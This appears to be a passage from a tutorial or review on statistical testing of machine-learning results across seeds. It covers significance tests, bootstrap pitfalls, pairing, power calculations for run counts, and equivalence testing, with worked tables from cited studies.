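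A claim that covers new training data needs new training sets. Researchers usually have only one collection, so they split it at random several times into training and test data. The splits overlap, which makes their results correlated. *Beyond Differences* (2026) gives a correction by Nadeau and Bengio (2003) for the variance of the mean difference over J splits:

s² × [ 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) ]

Here s² is the variance of the differences and ρ is the correlation between splits. With five splits and ρ = 0.2, the bracket is 0.45 instead of 0.20, so the standard error is 1.5 times as large as in an ordinary t-test. At this ρ, adding more splits cannot bring the bracket below 0.25, the value for four independent data sets.

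### Four tests on ten scores

In the invented comparison, one ensemble of method A scored 81.6% and one of method B scored 81.8%. Suppose the researcher now has five ensembles of each, and that both methods use the same seeds within each row of the table.

| Replicate (invented data) | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 0.1 |
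| 5 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 81.52 | 81.78 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

**Welch's t-test** ignores the pairing. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error, √(0.19²/5 + 0.13²/5) = 0.104, which gives t = 2.50. It then compares t with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve because the standard deviations are estimates. The degrees of freedom determine how heavy the tails are. Welch's test calculates them from both standard deviations, without assuming that the two are equal. Here there are 7.0 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.041.

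**The paired t-test** uses only the last column. The standard error is 0.18/√5 = 0.081, so t = 3.20. With four degrees of freedom, p = 0.033.

**The sign-flip test** also uses the last column but does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If the methods are equal and the differences are symmetric around zero, a difference of +0.4 is as likely as −0.4. The test goes through all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs and counts those whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed 0.26. All five differences are positive, so only two combinations qualify, all plus and all minus. The p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

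**The bootstrap** draws five differences at random with replacement, takes their mean and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these means, here 0.12 to 0.40.

| Test | p | 95% interval for B − A, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welch | 0.041 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Paired t | 0.033 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Sign-flip | 0.0625 | not calculated |
| Bootstrap of the differences | not calculated | 0.12 to 0.40 |

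With the same ten scores, the difference between the methods is significant under two tests but not under a third, so the researcher should choose the test before seeing the results.

With k pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value of a sign-flip test is 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.25 with three pairs, 0.125 with four, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. With fewer than six pairs, the test cannot reach p < 0.05, even if one method leads by 20 points in every pair. Once all differences have the same sign, the p-value carries little information about the size of the gain. In Reveron-Fonseca's comparisons with ten seeds, average leads of 4.5 and 34.1 points both had p = 0.002, the smallest value ten pairs allow.

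### How often the tests raise false alarms

The t-tests can give smaller p-values because they assume that scores follow a bell curve. This assumption is often reasonable, but not for training that occasionally goes wrong. Knopov and Shvai analysed a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same settings. The worst scored 8 percentage points below the median. Ten runs drawn at random from that collection have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds, so a small sample often misses the problem.

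Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated pairs of methods with equal average performance. They applied each statistical test 1,000 times per setting and counted false positives at the 0.05 level. Most tests had false-positive rates close to 5% when both methods' scores were normally distributed, even if one method's standard deviation was twice the other's. When one method's scores were normally distributed and the other's were strongly skewed with a larger spread, even the t-tests had false-positive rates of about 10%.

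In these simulations, the Mann–Whitney test had a false positive rate above 10% at every sample size when scores were bimodal and the two methods had unequal spreads. Researchers often use rank tests like this one when they have few runs or doubt that scores are normally distributed. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per method and against permutation tests with fewer than 10.

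The permutation test used by Colas and colleagues shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among all the scores, so unlike the sign-flip test, it needs no pairs. With three runs per method, there are 20 possible labellings and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four runs, the smallest is 0.029. A researcher who can run only four or five ensembles per method can therefore reach significance with this test but not with sign flips. The warning against small samples seems too strong when both methods have the same distribution of scores. In that case, a correctly computed permutation test cannot exceed its nominal false-alarm rate, so the excess that Colas and colleagues found probably comes from a detail of their code, such as how it handles ties.

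### Why the bootstrap interval is too narrow

In the invented example, the bootstrap interval is 38% shorter than the interval from the paired t-test, although both use the same five differences. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives two reasons. First, resampling treats the five differences as the whole population, so it in effect divides by n instead of n − 1 in the variance. This multiplies the interval's length by √(4/5), or 0.89. Second, the bootstrap ignores error in the estimated standard deviation. In effect, it uses the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, whereas the t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives 2.78. This multiplies the length by a further 0.71. Together, they reduce the interval to 63% of the t interval's length.

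For scores that follow a bell curve, an interval this short misses the true value 7.7% of the time on each side, instead of 2.5%, so it covers the true value about 85% of the time. With 20 values, it misses 3.6% of the time on each side. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* calls saving the bootstrap for small samples "backward", because the bootstrap does worst on small samples.

With three pairs of runs, a percentile bootstrap draws three differences with replacement, which gives 27 equally likely outcomes. In one of these, or 3.7%, all three draws are the smallest difference. Since 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval for the mean difference starts at the smallest difference and, by the same reasoning, ends at the largest. The interval therefore excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time when the two methods are equal.

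Two unpaired runs of each method give four possible differences between the methods. Knopov and Shvai show that the nominal 95% interval then runs from the lowest of these differences to the highest, so it contains zero only if the two methods' ranges of scores overlap. If the methods are equal, the four scores can fall in six equally likely orders, and the ranges don't overlap in two of them (AABB and BBAA). The interval therefore contains zero only two-thirds of the time.

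The bootstrap shows the same weakness on real scores. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), an earlier study by Colas and his colleagues, found that with few runs the bootstrap's false-alarm rate was around 10%, compared with slightly above 5% for Welch's test.

### Resampling only the test images

Many papers train each method once and bootstrap the test images. Knopov and Shvai simulated what happens when researchers use the resulting interval to make a claim about methods. Their two methods both had an average AUROC of 0.6, so the true difference was zero. Each run scored 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar inputs, and its true AUROC varied randomly with the seed. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 experiments and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained zero.

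When the standard deviation between seeds was 0.01, intervals from resampling only the test items contained zero about 53% of the time. This resampling varies the images but not the training runs, so the intervals had the same width however much the seeds varied. Coverage stayed near 53% from two runs per method to twelve, because averaging over more runs reduced the real error but also narrowed the intervals. A larger test set would lower coverage, because it would narrow the intervals without reducing the differences between seeds.

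Knopov and Shvai also tested a two-level bootstrap, which resamples the runs and then the items. In the same setting, its interval covered zero 83.5% of the time with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight. When the networks agreed more closely about individual items, coverage fell to 72.5% with two runs and was only 90% with five. When the seeds hardly mattered, coverage rose to 98–100%, because the method counts some of the item noise more than once. Knopov and Shvai recommend the Welch interval instead for two or three runs.

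### Du's test with three seeds

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a strict procedure for researchers with little computing power. They train both methods with the same few seeds and take the difference for each seed. They may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05. (The interval is a BCa interval, which adjusts the bootstrap for bias and skew.)

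Du tried it with three seeds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10N (the same photographs with error-prone human labels for training) and AG News (news headlines in four categories). The modified methods used label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident. Some also used stronger augmentation or, for text, dropped words at random.

| Data | Change to the method | Mean gain, in points | 95% bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
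|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing and augmentation | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | Label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | Smoothing and augmentation | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News | None | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
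| AG News | Label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News | Smoothing and dropped words | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

With three pairs, the exact p-value cannot be below 0.25, so Du's procedure could not have found a significant improvement, whatever the training results. (Values of 0.24 appear because Du drew sign combinations at random instead of going through all eight.) Du stresses that the procedure never found one and presents this as a useful safeguard. Rejecting every claim does prevent false alarms, but it cannot tell good methods from bad ones. Du expects the procedure to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but it needs at least six, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.0625.

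The rows without a change were meant to measure false alarms but could not, because Du trained the same method twice with the same seed. This produced identical networks and a difference of exactly zero. Measuring false alarms would require giving the two copies different seeds, repeating the whole comparison many times and counting the significant results.

Du also concludes that Welch's test is too optimistic with three runs. The test gave p < 0.05 in two of the six comparisons with a real change, both on AG News. Those changes were meant to improve accuracy, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they failed to. If all six pairs of methods had been equal, the chance of any p-value as low as 0.003 would have been about 2%, so the gain of 1.03 points is probably real.

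Du mentions a looser rule that requires only the bootstrap interval to lie above zero. Five of the six changes would pass, and in each of the five, all three differences were positive. If two methods perform equally well, all three differences will be positive one time in eight, so this rule would be too lenient.

### Does sharing a seed reduce the noise?

Pairing helps if the two methods tend to do well with the same seeds. The variance of the difference for one pair is

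Var(B − A) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the methods' scores across seeds. If both have the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 90%. A correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative one increases it. Du expects a positive correlation because both models do better on easy data splits and worse on hard ones. In Du's experiments, however, the split was the same for every seed, so this reason does not apply.

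Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, describes a case where pairing works very well. In a simulated economy, a government learned a tax policy with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for economic output and wealth inequality. With one of the training goals, the basic income lowered the index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few types of policy the government learns, and that adding a basic income rarely changes the type.

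Such a correlation is less likely in image classifiers, because even the one-bit change in Summers and Dinneen's experiments grew during training into nearly the full variation between runs. Starting from the same weights may still help when training is very short, because small differences have less time to grow.

Knopov and Shvai compared the scores that networks trained with two different methods gave to the same images. The correlation was 0.878 for networks with the same seed and 0.876 for networks with different seeds. Both values are high because an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for the others, but sharing a seed barely raised the correlation. The comparison involves only four networks and concerns scores for single images, so it is indirect evidence about accuracy.

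They also report correlations between the accuracies of whole runs. For small CIFAR-10 networks over ten shared seeds, the correlation was −0.23 between two optimisers and −0.44 between two activation functions, neither distinguishable from zero. Two ways of fine-tuning BERT had a correlation of 0.48 over 25 pairs, but the runs in each pair started from the same pretrained model and so shared much more than a seed.

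Reveron-Fonseca compared two agents on the same 30 seeds, which set the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the agents' random actions. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If the scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±4.3 points. The paired interval was 20.8 to 29.5 points, or about ±4.4, so pairing removed essentially no noise.

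Pairing can widen the confidence interval when there are few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it when in doubt on the grounds that it does no harm. Three runs of each method give a t-test four degrees of freedom if their standard deviations are similar, but three paired differences give it only two, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing must reduce the noise enough to offset the larger multiplier, which takes a correlation of more than 0.5 with three pairs and about 0.3 with five. So few scores can't show whether the correlation is that high. In the invented table it is 0.42, but with five pairs the 95% interval for the true value runs from about −0.7 to 0.95.

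Pairing runs is a good choice when they share a data split, a simulated environment or a pretrained model. If they share only a seed, it is safer to give the methods different seeds, so that their scores are independent, and compare them with Welch's test.

### Varying more than the seed

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation in a benchmark score. They studied five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, outlining objects in images, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune molecules. For each source, they trained 200 times while holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they redrew the training and test examples from the full collection each time.

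Redrawing the data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the data order. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) 20 times with each of three search methods caused, on average, about as much variation as the initial weights.

This result is compatible with Jain and Bates's finding that the training data mattered less than the seed, because they looked at predictions for fixed test images, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues replaced the test images too. On Bouthillier and colleagues' three classification tasks, redrawing the data caused about as much variation as the limited number of test examples would cause alone. Much of this variation should cancel when both methods use the same splits, which is the strongest argument for pairing by split.

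Any choice that stays fixed across runs makes their scores correlated. Let v be the variance of a single score and ρ the correlation between runs. The variance of an average over k runs is then

v/k + [(k − 1)/k] × ρv

As the number of runs k grows, the variance of their mean approaches ρv instead of zero, where v is the variance of a single result and ρ is the share of it that comes from choices fixed across the runs. If the fixed choices account for half of the variance, a thousand runs estimate the mean no more precisely than two fully independent ones. The reported standard deviation doesn't reflect this limit, because it includes only the variation between the runs.

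The experiments confirmed that using a single hyperparameter search limits how much precision extra runs can add. When only the initial weights varied, as in most papers, 100 runs were at best as precise as two repetitions of the entire procedure, including the hyperparameter search. Varying only the data splits raised this to between two and ten repetitions, depending on the task, and varying everything except the hyperparameters raised it to between two and 100. A hundred runs with one hyperparameter search took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 separate searches. Randomising the data, weights, order and augmentation together improves precision without extra computing time, though on some tasks the single hyperparameter search remains a serious limitation.

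This advice applies to broad claims about a method. Someone who wants to know only which method does better on the standard test set, with given settings, should keep the test set and settings fixed.

### How often A beats B

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often a run of A scores higher than a run of B. They estimate this probability, P(A > B), as the share of pairs in which A scores higher, with a 95% interval from a bootstrap over the pairs. They consider A better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. In their five tasks, the 0.75 threshold separated noise from typical published improvements.

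They recommend 29 runs per method. The number comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, with the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed improvements both set at 5%:

N ≥ [ (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)) ]² = 28.9

The Mann–Whitney test compares every run of A with every run of B, 841 comparisons in all, but the proposed procedure uses only 29 pairs. A has to win at least 20 of them for the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.5. If A's true probability of winning a pair is 0.75, it wins at least 20 pairs 83% of the time rather than 95%. The rule is also weaker than its threshold of 0.75 suggests, because 20 wins are a share of only 0.69 but still pass, since the upper end of the interval is above 0.75.

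In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Comparing averages of 50 runs missed about 90% of them. The new rule missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time. The averages did badly because the simulation required a lead of about two standard deviations of a single run, regardless of how many runs were averaged. A t-test requires a smaller lead as the number of runs grows. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge this, so their result is an argument against fixed thresholds, not against t-tests.

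If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation of a single score. For CIFAR-10 networks with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, that is a lead of 0.14 points. The scores of large ensembles vary less, so a smaller and perhaps unimportant lead would meet the same threshold. For ensembles of five, following the recommendation would also mean training 145 networks per method.

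## How many runs and members a claim of a given size needs

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method to detect a lead of about one standard deviation, however many points that is. A researcher testing a gain of 0.2 points should calculate how many runs are needed to detect a gain of that size.

### Detecting a difference of size D

Suppose each method gets n independent runs, and a single score has standard deviation σ. The number of runs follows in four steps:

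1. The mean of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two such means has a standard error of σ × √(2/n).
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. The observed difference scatters around the true difference D. It exceeds the threshold with 80% probability if D lies 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.
4. D must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

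Setting D equal to 2.80 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

runs per method = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/D)² = 15.7 × (σ/D)²

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. At the conventional 80%, a comparison misses one such difference in five. Raising the power to 90% increases the factor from 15.7 to 21.0. Leaving out the 0.84 would lower the factor to 7.7, but the test would miss a real difference of size D half the time.

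*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* gives a standard deviation of 0.15 points for single CIFAR-10 networks. At that value, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 9 runs per method, and detecting 0.1 points takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the runs. For an ensemble method, one run is a whole ensemble. Banerjee and colleagues' ensembles of five networks had a standard deviation of 0.18 points, so detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 13 ensembles, or 65 networks, per method.

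These counts are slightly too low. A t-test has to estimate σ from the same few scores, which raises its threshold above 1.96. Adding one run per method makes up for this almost exactly. (The usual correction is 1.96²/4, or 0.96 runs.)

| Method | Standard deviation, in points | D, in points | Runs by the formula | Runs with the correction | Networks per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.15 | 0.2 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
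| Single networks | 0.15 | 0.1 | 36 | 37 | 37 |
| Ensembles of five | 0.18 | 0.2 | 13 | 14 | 70 |
| Ensembles of five | 0.18 | 0.1 | 51 | 52 | 260 |

By the same calculation, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, three runs per method give 80% power only for differences of about 0.46 points or more, and five runs give it for differences of about 0.30 or more. If the true difference is 0.2 points, three runs per method will detect it about one time in four.

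For paired runs, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the number of pairs as 8 × (s/D)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If the two scores in a pair are independent, s² equals 2σ² and the two formulas agree. The caption of the tutorial's power chart understates the number of pairs needed to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It gives nearly 80, but the formula gives 200.

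### The standard deviation has to fit the setting

Two experiments on the same data set can have very different standard deviations. Summers and Dinneen measured a standard deviation of 0.26 points on CIFAR-10, which raises the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.2 points from 9 to 27. The 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that Knopov and Shvai analysed had a standard deviation of 1.36 points. With that value, the formula gives 726 runs to detect the same difference.

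The number of ensembles a comparison needs depends on the dataset. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) reports the accuracy of 11-member deep ensembles, averaged over five replicates, with a standard error of 0.09 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Multiplying by √5 gives standard deviations of about 0.20 and 0.045. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would therefore take 16 such ensembles per method on CIFAR-100 and three on CIFAR-10.

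The formula needs the standard deviation between independent runs of the same method. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, in its place. Mistakes of this kind can be large in either direction:

- In the Greek-reasoning experiments, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a test of 1,000 questions implies.
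- For the SST-2 task, which is to judge the sentiment of film reviews, Knopov and Shvai calculate that wrongly adding the sampling error of a shared test set to the measured variation would raise one requirement from 5 runs to 20.
- For Banerjee and colleagues' ensembles of five, using the members' standard deviation of 0.56 points instead of the ensembles' 0.18 would give 124 ensembles instead of 13.

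Reducing the standard deviation can take less effort than adding runs. On CIFAR-10, most of the 0.15-point standard deviation came from the limited number of test images, and the networks' true accuracies varied by about 0.03 points. A test set of 40,000 images instead of 10,000 would lower the standard deviation to about 0.08 points, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points would then take 10 runs instead of 36.

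In reinforcement learning, part of the variation can come from the random choices an agent makes during testing. Reveron-Fonseca separates this part by testing the same trained weights repeatedly on the same maps. When this part is large, repeating the test helps without further training.

### A pilot measures the standard deviation poorly

A researcher without earlier data can train a few pilot runs, n in total, and compute the standard deviation of their scores, s. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from s × √((n − 1)/b) to s × √((n − 1)/a), where a and b cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the interval for that number is even wider.

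| Pilot runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs required, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.63 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.77 to 1.3 |

If we estimate from a pilot of three runs that 9 runs per method are enough, the true requirement could be anywhere from 3 to about 350. With a pilot of ten runs, it could be anywhere from 5 to 30. Even 100 runs leave some doubt about the standard deviation, and Summers and Dinneen report theirs as 0.26 ± 0.02.

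Pooling the runs of several methods gives a better estimate of the standard deviation if each method's results vary by a similar amount between runs. Five runs of each of two methods narrow its interval to between 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimates the standard deviation of the loss between runs by pooling 16 configurations of a small language model that differ in the design changes they include. One configuration has five runs and the others have two each. Two runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation of a single configuration well, but together the 35 runs give 19 degrees of freedom and an estimate of 0.0036. The true value should lie between 0.8 and 1.5 times that estimate if all configurations vary equally and their errors are independent. The paper warns that the errors may not be independent, because the configurations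 share streams of training data.

This design also uses every run to assess every change. Each change is switched on in half of the configurations, so two seeds per configuration give 16 runs with the change and 16 without it. The standard error of each comparison is about 0.0013. However, the comparison measures a change's average effect across the other settings, which can hide a change that helps only in some of them.

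With one seed per configuration, the paper had to estimate the noise from the sizes of the measured effects, assuming that most changes do nothing. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 for an effect, whereas the repeated runs imply about 0.0018 for one seed. The estimate is probably higher because more of the changes had an effect than the method assumes.

### Splitting a budget between members and replicates

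A researcher who can train 30 networks per method can group them into ten ensembles of three, six of five or three of ten. The standard deviations that Banerjee and colleagues measured show how precise each choice would be. The last column of the table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for the difference between two methods, calculated with Welch's t-test on the assumption that both methods vary equally.

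| Networks per method | Split | Standard deviation of one ensemble, in points | Standard error of the mean, in points | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 ensembles of 3 | 0.25 | 0.079 | ±0.23 |
| 30 | 6 ensembles of 5 | 0.18 | 0.073 | ±0.23 |
| 30 | 3 ensembles of 10 | 0.14 | 0.081 | ±0.32 |
| 300 | 60 ensembles of 5 | 0.18 | 0.023 | ±0.07 |
| 300 | 30 ensembles of 10 | 0.14 | 0.026 | ±0.07 |
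| 300 | 10 ensembles of 30 | 0.10 | 0.032 | ±0.09 |
| 300 | 3 ensembles of 100 | 0.08 | 0.046 | ±0.18 |

The three ways of dividing 30 networks into ensembles give similar standard errors because the standard deviation of small ensembles falls roughly as 1/√M. It falls more slowly for large ensembles, so thirty ensembles of 10 give a much smaller standard error than three ensembles of 100.

Three ensembles of ten members still give a less precise comparison than six ensembles of five. With three scores per method, the t-test multiplies the standard error by 2.78, compared with 2.23 for six scores, and the confidence interval is more than a third wider.

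The split between members and replicates should depend on the ensemble size of interest as well as on precision, because each split measures the method at a different size, and the ranking of two methods can change with size. Someone who plans to use ensembles of ten, or makes a claim about them, should fix M at ten and use the rest of the budget for replicates. The 1/M formula can convert Brier scores from one size to another, but not accuracies.

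### Showing that one method is as good as another

Many papers cite a nonsignificant difference as evidence that a method performs as well as one that needs more compute. A small experiment is likely to produce such a result even when the methods differ. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* acknowledges that its three seeds can rule out only a large effect. With three runs per method, the 95% interval for the difference extends 2.3 standard deviations to each side. If the standard deviation is 0.15 points, two methods with identical observed means could still differ by up to 0.34 points.

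In that paper, a difference counts as significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three runs per method, this threshold corresponds to p = 0.07, which is slightly more lenient than the usual 5% level.

An equivalence test assumes that two methods differ by a meaningful amount and requires evidence against that assumption. The researcher first fixes an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that is still unimportant in practice. She then runs two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that B is worse than A by δ or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that B is better by δ or more. If she rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level, she can call the methods equivalent within the margin.

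The result is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter. Showing that B is not meaningfully worse requires only that the lower end of the interval be above −δ.

In the invented comparison of five ensembles per method, B led by 0.26 points, with a 90% interval of 0.06 to 0.46 from Welch's test. With a margin of 0.5 points, the methods are equivalent, although the difference is also significant (p = 0.041). Both can be true because B is probably better, but by an amount the researcher had decided was too small to matter. With a margin of 0.2 points, she could not claim equivalence.

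Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs for such a claim. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so it fits inside the margin only if the observed difference is closer to zero than δ minus 1.645 standard errors. If the methods are truly equal, the observed difference falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The margin must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, and

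runs per method = 2 × 2.93² × (σ/δ)² = 17.1 × (σ/δ)²

With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, showing that two methods are equivalent takes 10 runs per method for a margin of 0.2 points and 39 for a margin of 0.1. This is about as many runs as it takes to detect a difference of the same size. The small-sample version of the formula, which uses the t distribution instead of the normal distribution, adds about one run. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs per method because they found the formula unreliable below that.

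The formula assumes the two methods are exactly equal. If one is slightly better, its true lead uses up part of the margin, and the number of runs needed rises quickly. If the lead is as large as the margin, no number of runs is enough.

### An experiment with two runs per method

Knopov and Shvai developed the procedure after Knopov compared two ways of training joint energy-based models, which classify images and also estimate how typical an image is. Knopov ran each method twice and scored it by its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images. The methods reached 0.7022 and 0.7079, a difference of 0.0057, and the margin was 0.01.

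The difference of 0.0056 is inside the margin of 0.01, but its 90% interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043. The interval is this wide because Welch's test has only about 1.2 degrees of freedom here, so it multiplies the standard error of 0.0080 by about 4.7. If the two methods had varied equally, the multiplier would have been 2.92 and the half-width 0.023, which is still too wide to fit inside the margin, however close the two averages are. The test could have succeeded only if the runs of each method had agreed unusually closely. In simulations with equal variation for both methods, the test succeeded about 3% of the time.

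For 80% power, the formula gives 12 runs per method, again assuming the methods are equal. If the true difference is 0.0056, 12 runs give only 36% power, and reaching 80% takes about 42. With equal methods, widening the margin to 0.02 would lower the requirement from 12 runs to the minimum of five, and narrowing it to 0.005 would raise it to 45.

All these counts depend on a standard deviation estimated from only four runs. Knopov and Shvai calculate that, given these data, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 4 to several thousand, so they treat the figure of 12 runs as an order of magnitude. The conclusion that two runs were too few is much safer, because it holds for every plausible standard deviation.

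The average also hides differences between the methods that go in opposite directions on different collections. The newer method led by 0.028 on photographs of house numbers and trailed by 0.012 on one collection of scenes. Both differences are larger than the margin, so even a successful test on the average would not have shown that the methods are interchangeable on each collection.

### From five runs to 636

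Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on two public collections of real training runs. The first is the 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks, and the second is MultiBERTs, which contains 25 copies of BERT pretrained from different seeds and then fine-tuned on standard language tasks. The table shows how many runs each method needs for 80% power with a margin of one percentage point, assuming the methods are equal.

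| Task | Test examples | Standard deviation, in points | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 9,815 | 0.21 | 3, raised to 5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 872 | 0.49 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, small networks | 10,000 | 1.36 | 33 |
| RTE (a small test of logical inference) | 277 | 6.09 | 636 |

The three language tasks used the same pretrained models and the same recipe, yet the number of runs they need differs by a factor of more than 100. For RTE, even a margin of five points takes 27 runs per method, and a claim of equivalence within one point would take more runs than any realistic budget allows.

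Knopov and Shvai checked the predicted power directly by repeatedly drawing two separate groups of runs from the 1,000 networks and testing them for equivalence. All the runs used the same method, so the true difference was zero. With 12 runs per group and a margin of 1.73 points, the formula predicted that 83% of draws would succeed, and 79% did. With five runs per group, it predicted 12%, and 38% succeeded. Small groups often contain none of the few badly trained networks, so their scores vary less than those of the whole collection.

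In one comparison of methods from the collections, two optimisers were equivalent within one point over ten matched pairs of runs, with a 90% interval of −0.80 to 0.77 for the difference. Only 4% of the subsets of two pairs, 3% of the subsets of three and 7% of the subsets of five would have supported that conclusion.

On SST-2, changing the learning rate made a difference of 0.84 points over 25 pairs. The upper end of the interval was 1.01, just outside the one-point margin. If the true difference is 0.84 points, the formula gives 116 runs per method, compared with 6 for equal methods.

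### Planning from a pilot

A natural plan is to train five pilot runs per method, use their standard deviation in the formula to calculate how many runs are needed, and then train that many new runs for the actual test. Knopov and Shvai tried this 5,000 times on the CIFAR-10 networks, with a target of 80% power and margins of 1.73 points and one point.

| How the number of runs was chosen | Median runs per method | Average total for both methods, pilot included | Equivalence shown |
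|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation known in advance | 12 and 33 | 24 and 66 | 79% and 80% |
| Pilot's standard deviation | 9 and 24 | 34 and 77 | 66% and 60% |
| Upper 80% confidence bound from the pilot | 14 and 39 | 50 and 121 | 80% and 78% |

In each cell, the first number is for the wider margin. Experiments sized using the pilot's own standard deviation were too small about two-thirds of the time, both because a variance estimated from few runs is more often below the true variance than above it and because pilots often include none of the rare, badly trained networks.

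The remedy in the last row replaces the estimated variance with an upper confidence bound. For two methods with five pilot runs each, this multiplies the variance by 1.74 and so raises the planned number of runs by about three-quarters. The multiplier is 2.43 with three pilot runs per method and 1.40 with ten. The good results in the table come from one collection with a true difference of zero, so the remedy may work less well elsewhere.

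Knopov and Shvai advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test. If the test includes those runs, the number of runs depends on some of the data being tested, which can change the error rates. Reveron-Fonseca avoided this problem by fixing the total at 30 seeds, three of them for a pilot, before training anything, so the pilot's results could not influence the number of runs.

### Run counts in other fields

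Several other studies from 2026 have worked out how many runs their own comparisons need.

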